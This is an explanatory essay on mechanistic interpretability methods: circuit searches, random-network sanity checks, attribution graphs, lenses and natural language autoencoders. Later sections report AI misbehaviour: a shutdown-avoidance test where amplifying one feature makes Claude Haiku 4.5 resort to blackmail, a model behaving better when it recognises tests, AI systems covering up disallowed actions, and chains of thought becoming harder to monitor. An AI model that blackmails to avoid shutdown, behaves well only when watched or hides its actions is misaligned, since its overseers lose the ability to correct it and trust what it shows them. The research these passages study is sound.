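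These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Even if a circuit of 10,000 connections contained all of a circuit of 10, the two would share only 0.1 per cent of their connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statements, the disagreement fell to 27 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits of equal size. The searches therefore find something real, but an analyst relying on a single search could easily name the wrong layers.

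Two circuits with different connections might still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues this about circuits extracted from inputs of different frequency. The circuits looked specialised, but each also worked on the other inputs, and their internal representations were interchangeable. Mahale also tested this but found almost no agreement in how the circuits behaved (0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two results may be compatible, since many of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections and may have been too small to do the task properly.

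### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed related to the people's emotions. The analysis involved so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The paper's first remedy is to apply the same method to random versions of the network and see whether the real one does better. If there are *B* random versions, the p-value is

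*p* = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 20 random versions matches the real network, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

The researchers tried this on probes that predict whether a film review is positive from the activations of BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. A random network still gives "wonderful" and "terrible" different activations, so a probe can learn to tell them apart even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

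Some results pass the test. Probes for parts of speech beat the random versions in BERT's middle layers. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, probes for a place's location did clearly better in the last layers than when those layers had random weights. Some of the location information was already in the embeddings, so comparing the probes with guessing would have overstated what the layers contributed.

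Learned features need the same comparison. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well for interpretability as features from the trained models. The random models' features may have responded only to particular words. Such features are easy to describe but are not evidence of what a model has learned.

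In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) used trained models but restricted the autoencoders, for example by giving their features random directions. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did as well at changing the model's output in intended ways (0.73 compared with 0.72). The second result matters most for circuits, because researchers usually rely on interventions to confirm what a feature does. A successful intervention is much better evidence if researchers also show that random features do worse. Neither study is about transcoders, which most attribution graphs use, but researchers label and test transcoder features in much the same way.

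Beating a random network is still a weak test. The two copies in the tiny network at the start of this section would pass it easily, but that would not show which of the three circuits was right.

### Features that only looked like reasoning

Some studies have identified "reasoning features" by picking the features that differ most between texts with and without step-by-step reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these features respond to words common in written reasoning, such as "wait" and "let".

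A simplified example illustrates why sparse autoencoders would favour words like "wait". Suppose that reasoning text always has an activation of 1 in the direction for "wait", while the reasoning itself is spread over 100 other directions at 0.1 each. The two parts are equally large, since 100 × 0.1² = 1². A standard sparsity penalty reduces every value by a fixed amount, say 0.2, and sets anything smaller to zero. This leaves "wait" at 0.8 and all 100 reasoning directions at zero.

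The test on real features covered six models and 22 combinations of model, layer and set of reasoning texts. For each combination, it used the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. Inserting a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary text, for instance three single words or one three-word phrase, significantly raised the activation of 45 to 90 per cent of the features. These figures include small effects, and each feature's result comes from whichever way of inserting words worked best. In the 14 main combinations, the effect was large for 23 to 66 per cent of the features.

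For features that the inserted words did not activate, the researchers had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples. It wrote ordinary text that activated the feature and rewordings of reasoning text that did not. Many features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The procedure classified none of the 248 features examined as a genuine reasoning feature.

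This standard is demanding because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find exceptions, and a few were enough to count against a feature. An undisputed feature, such as one for Texas, might also respond to some unrelated text in a search that long, so it would help to know how many such features pass the same test. The result also applies only to single features. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning may be spread over many features, as their own argument suggests. But the study shows that a difference in a feature's activation between two sets of texts is poor evidence for a label like "reasoning", and an attribution graph built from such labels would give a convincing but false explanation.

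### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so physicists don't have to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and suggest that researchers say what an explanation is for, such as predicting a model's behaviour or controlling it.

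The comparison works only if the explanations keep making the same predictions, and rival circuits may not. In the tiny network with two copies of X, all three circuits predict the output correctly on every input. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, because one copy is enough, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. The circuit with only A makes the same error when the researcher sets B to 1 instead, so only the circuit with both predicts every result.

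Choosing the simplest explanation would have ruled out that circuit at the start, because one of its parts is redundant. Extra interventions can therefore identify the right explanation when choosing the simplest one would be a mistake. In a large model, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that, until those interventions are found, researchers report all the explanations that fit, with a measure of uncertainty, instead of picking one.

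New prompts can also help decide between rival explanations, but only if the explanations predict different results. The two-name circuit correctly predicted that the model would make more mistakes when both names were repeated, but another plausible circuit might have predicted the same thing.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests asking whether different methods find equivalent features, which may be easier to answer than whether any of them has found the true ones. Agreement would be encouraging, though methods with the same bias could make the same mistake. The circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP have low overlap, which suggests that circuit searches are still some way from agreeing.

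Shared benchmarks at least make the methods comparable. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, 2025) has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model represents a particular variable. Researchers can develop a method on public examples, but the final score comes from a private test set. In the circuit track, they submit circuits of several sizes for each method, and the benchmark measures faithfulness across the whole range so that they can't raise a method's score by picking its best size.

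*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two approaches to finding circuits worked particularly well in a competition based on MIB: combining the results of several methods, and removing parts whose effect on the model's behaviour was unstable. Both make a circuit depend less on chance in a single search. But because the benchmark scores circuits by their faithfulness, two very different circuits can both score well, and the ranking might change if the benchmark replaced the parts of the model outside the circuit in a different way.

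## Have these tools helped to find or fix faulty reasoning?

Benchmarks such as MIB score a circuit on how well it reproduces a model's behaviour. A more practical test is whether the circuit helps someone catch or correct a mistake on a task with a known answer. It should also do this better than methods that take less work, such as training a probe, steering the model or reading its output.

### Spotting a wrong step

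In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues used attribution graphs to try to detect errors in a chain of thought. They replaced the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with per-layer transcoders and built a graph for each reasoning step. They summarized each graph with the same set of measurements, such as how many features were active in each layer, how much those features influenced the output and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier on labelled examples to predict from these measurements whether a step was wrong.

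The steps came from Boolean logic expressions, multi-step arithmetic, and the school maths problems in GSM8K. A simple program could check the first two kinds. For GSM8K, a larger Llama model judged each step, and the researchers reviewed a substantial share of its labels by hand.

Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 50 per cent. The table compares the graph classifier with the best of ten simpler methods on each kind of problem, and also shows how it did on problems it wasn't trained on:

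| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 76 | 70 | 44 |
| Arithmetic | 62 | 92 | 57 |
| GSM8K | 46 | 55 | 70 |
| All three | 65 | 91 | 71 |
| Best simpler method | 59 | 76 | 63 |

The graph classifier outperformed the simpler methods every time on familiar problems. On unfamiliar ones, it did worse than the best simpler method in five of six cases, and worse than guessing in two. One classifier can cover several tasks, but only if someone has labelled errors from each of them.

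The comparison also favours the graphs because most of the simpler methods use no labelled errors, including the best one on arithmetic and GSM8K, a score computed from the model's logits. Only the two probes learned from the same labels as the graph method, and they did surprisingly poorly, scoring between 53 and 56 per cent on every set. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which probes predicted whether a model's three-digit additions were right and also worked on some school maths problems. Steps in these datasets may be harder to judge, or Zhao and colleagues may have tested a weak kind of probe.

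It's also unclear how much the connections in the graph matter. Leaving out the numbers that describe them lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5 to 90.9 per cent, while leaving out the numbers for the features' activity and influence lowered it to 88.3 per cent.

In practice, the classifier would raise too many false alarms. To catch 95 per cent of the arithmetic errors, it would have to flag 37 per cent of the correct steps. In the Boolean set, where only 0.2 per cent of the steps were wrong, it would have to flag 79 per cent of the correct ones, or roughly 400 false alarms for every error caught. The program that supplied the labels can already find every error in both sets from the text. Zhao and colleagues say their method needs too much computation for everyday use and present it as a way to study errors.

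The researchers used the graph to correct errors in the model's reasoning. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly got 14 for the inner sum but then multiplied it by 7, when it should have added 7 first. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers traced the warning to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by amplifying a feature that was too weak.

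These two repairs were hand-picked. Switching off a last-layer feature may also do little more than stop the model from writing a multiplication, because the feature is so close to the output, and it doesn't explain why the model began one too early. Anthropic's study of questions asked with harmful intent comes closer to a systematic repair, since suppressing one feature restored most of the lost accuracy across a set of questions.

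### Answers drawn from documents

Many AI products search for relevant documents and add passages from them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model can still answer wrongly when the passages contain the right answer. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in attribution graphs from Llama 3 8B Instruct. From each of three sets of questions that require combining several passages, they took 500 answers that another language model judged right and 500 that it judged wrong. They merged the features at each token position, so their graphs show which tokens influenced which others but not which concepts were involved.

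The graphs for right answers had longer paths, more connections, and influence spread over more tokens than the graphs for wrong answers. They also showed more activity in the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, while wrong answers relied more on early layers. When the passages mixed useful and distracting material, wrong answers tended to come from runs in which the passages dominated and the question had little lasting influence. Guo and colleagues built an error detector from these differences. They also designed an intervention that strengthens the question's influence, and report that it can correct some wrong answers.

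Their diagnosis is plausible, but the right and wrong answers came from different questions. If harder questions produce differently shaped graphs, the same contrast would appear even if the shape had nothing to do with the errors. Some of their interpretation is also loose. They define one measure as the share of cases where two nodes feed a third, but treat a high value as a sign that one node feeds several. The pattern held in all three sets and in a second model, Qwen-3 8B. But the sets all contain the same kind of question, so this doesn't contradict the poor transfer that Zhao and colleagues found between different kinds of question.

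### Training only the parts that help

Prakash and colleagues, working with Apple, changed the model's weights. They noted that a model often fails on a problem it can solve on another attempt. For each problem, they generated a right and a wrong solution, then searched for the word where the two outcomes diverged.

Researchers took a solution that Gemma 2 9B had written to a problem about a school class. They gave the model longer and longer beginnings of that solution, let it finish each time, and noted where the final answer changed. The answer depended on the word after "6 girls were absent, but". If that word was "the", the model went on to the right answer, and if it was "no", it didn't.

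They then looked for the parts of the model that favoured "the" over "no". Each attention component and MLP neuron got a mask value *m* between 0 and 1, and its output *h* became

*h*′ = (1 + *m*) *h*

A part with *m* = 0 is unchanged, and one with *m* = 1 has its output doubled. Training adjusted the masks to minimise

loss = −(logit of "the" − logit of "no") + λ Σ *m*

The second term penalises every amplified part, so only the most helpful ones keep a high value. In the last stage, the researchers trained only the selected parts for 50 steps to prefer the right word at each such turning point.

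The researchers tested the modified models on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with 100 templates for school maths problems and 50 versions of each. Accuracy rose by up to 11.4 per cent, and the method changed as little as 1.59 per cent of the components. These are the best figures across several models and may not come from the same one. Scores on three tests of general knowledge and truthfulness hardly fell.

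That is a real improvement on problems with known answers, but the researchers split the versions of each template between training and testing. Training therefore included close variants of every test problem whose template was hard for the model, and the gain may not carry over to new kinds of problem. The gain also isn't strong evidence that the masks found the circuit the model normally uses. Doubling a part's output is closer to steering than to patching, and Hase and colleagues had already shown that edits can succeed at layers where causal tracing finds little. The method uses no attribution graph, and the most readable part of the diagnosis, the word where a solution went wrong, came from rerunning the model without examining its internals.

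### Choosing which feature to change

Correcting an error by changing a feature requires choosing the right feature, and features with similar labels can have different effects. The May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, another set of preliminary results, describes two features that are active when a model is asked for the colour of grass. Both respond to "green" in computer code and promote the word. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

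The difference lies in what the two features connect to. The one that matters connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other connects to features for hex codes, the six-character labels programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed the second feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

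To find out whether such connections are useful in general, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when they suppressed it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the position of the right one:

score = (position − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random ranking averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance, when given only the texts that most activate each feature. Adding the words each feature promotes improved the score to 0.446, and adding its downstream features instead improved it to 0.381. With all three, the score was 0.355. In a group of four features, improving from 0.457 to 0.355 would move the right feature from an average position of 2.4 to 2.1.

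The connections contain information that the usual descriptions lack, though the gain is modest and is based on ten groups. Prediction is useful when there are too many features to try, but with so few candidates it would be easier to steer with each one and see what happens.

The researchers also applied the idea to a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 can avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, which it normally refuses to do. Of several features related to desperation, only one connected to features for acting on it, and the others connected to features for discussing it. Amplifying the first made the model resort to blackmail, but amplifying the others did not. This is a reason to monitor that feature, but it does not show that the feature causes misbehaviour in ordinary use.

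### The labour of reading a graph

When Anthropic introduced its attribution graphs in March 2025, it said people needed a few hours to understand the circuits in them, even for prompts of only tens of words. If each token's graph took two hours, analyzing a 1,000-token chain of thought would take about a year of full-time work.

Researchers have automated parts of this work. Zhao and colleagues' classifier works without anyone reading the graph, but a person still had to examine the features to learn what had gone wrong in the multiplication example. Patel and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini grouped features well on questions where the expected step was already known. Opus did much worse when it had to judge which of several similar features mattered. Labelling features seems easier to automate than judging which ones explain the answer.

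### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own. Learned features left an approximation error that showed no sign of disappearing, and self-repair made interventions hard to interpret. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, which involved large models, long chains of thought and complex environments.

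The team now starts from a task with a measurable result and tries the simplest methods first, developing new ones only if those fail. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better.

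This result counts against the hope that detailed decomposition would be useful in practice. Google DeepMind had a similar result from its research on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team expected classifiers built on learned features to outperform ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. It still found the features useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal in a model. Attribution graphs are also most useful for this kind of discovery.

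Anthropic's team made a related move a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026), the team had long aimed to explain models completely by splitting them into interpretable components. Over the past year it had turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misbehaviour not mentioned in a model's output and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

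Much of Lindsey's argument is about urgency. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, so investigators need to establish what led to each incident. Reading the output is also becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

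These are arguments for looking inside models more, but with methods that work on long transcripts. A graph that takes hours of work to explain one token is poorly suited to an investigation that may cover thousands of actions.

### Faster readouts

One quicker method is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns an activation in a middle layer into a list of related words. Anthropic introduced it in 2026 in research on what Anthropic calls a global workspace, meaning internal content that a model uses without writing it out. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it describes how much each word's score would change if each number in the activation rose slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions and applies the average to the activation *h*:

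word scores ≈ *J̄* *h*, where *J̄* = (*J*₁ + *J*₂ + … + *J*ₙ) / *n*

If an activation is (2, 1) and the average slopes for "Texas" are 0.8 and 0.1, its score for "Texas" is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.7. Once somebody has computed the average for a layer, each new reading takes only a multiplication and doesn't require training a transcoder or pruning a graph.

Averaging makes the lens fast but loses detail. If an activation raises a word's score at half the positions and lowers it equally at the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens shows nothing. Anthropic's improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, computes a separate average for each group and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weights mostly serve to discard groups that give poor readings. The J++ lens also filters out spurious words, and in Anthropic's tests it recovered the intermediate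 steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

Even with a better average, a lens can't show where a concept came from or whether the model used it. On the Dallas prompt, a lens could detect the unused "Texas" that Zahedi and colleagues found at the last token. Patching is therefore still useful alongside a lens, and the lens can suggest what to patch without hours of graph reading.

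Natural language autoencoders produce whole descriptions of activations instead of single words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have preserved much of the information.

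During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but didn't mention it, and the researchers checked their findings with other methods. In a benchmark with a known answer, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents with the descriptions outperformed the baselines. This result comes closer to the test DeepMind asks for than most circuit studies do.

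But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions. An online essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that the describing model can invent the reasoning that investigators are trying to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement. A description also doesn't explain the mechanism. It might show that a model had recognised a test, but not which words in the prompt led it to do so or how the recognition changed the answer.

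### The case for continuing with circuits

According to the same essay, judging interpretability by practical results will push out the work that produces understanding, because circuit researchers have to pay for expensive tools and compete with methods that don't need them, so only work that scores well survives. A reader who commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps. The historical argument does little to settle the dispute, since it would justify almost any research programme that hasn't worked yet.

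A better argument for full circuits is that they could reveal errors a model will make on inputs nobody has tried. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the goal as reading a network the way people read a computer program, with a description that holds in every context. A lens or a single-prompt graph covers only the text it is applied to. A general description would matter most for rare failures that ordinary testing would miss. The goal is distant even for that tiny model, although Goodfire's results with neurons give some reason to think the units of such a description may be easier to find than researchers had assumed.

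Google DeepMind doesn't rule this out and calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several". It wants to judge that bet by results on tasks too, but it counts a correct prediction about a model's behaviour as a result. By that standard, the GPT-2 circuit for choosing between two names had a modest success in 2022, when researchers used it to correctly predict one kind of mistake the model makes.
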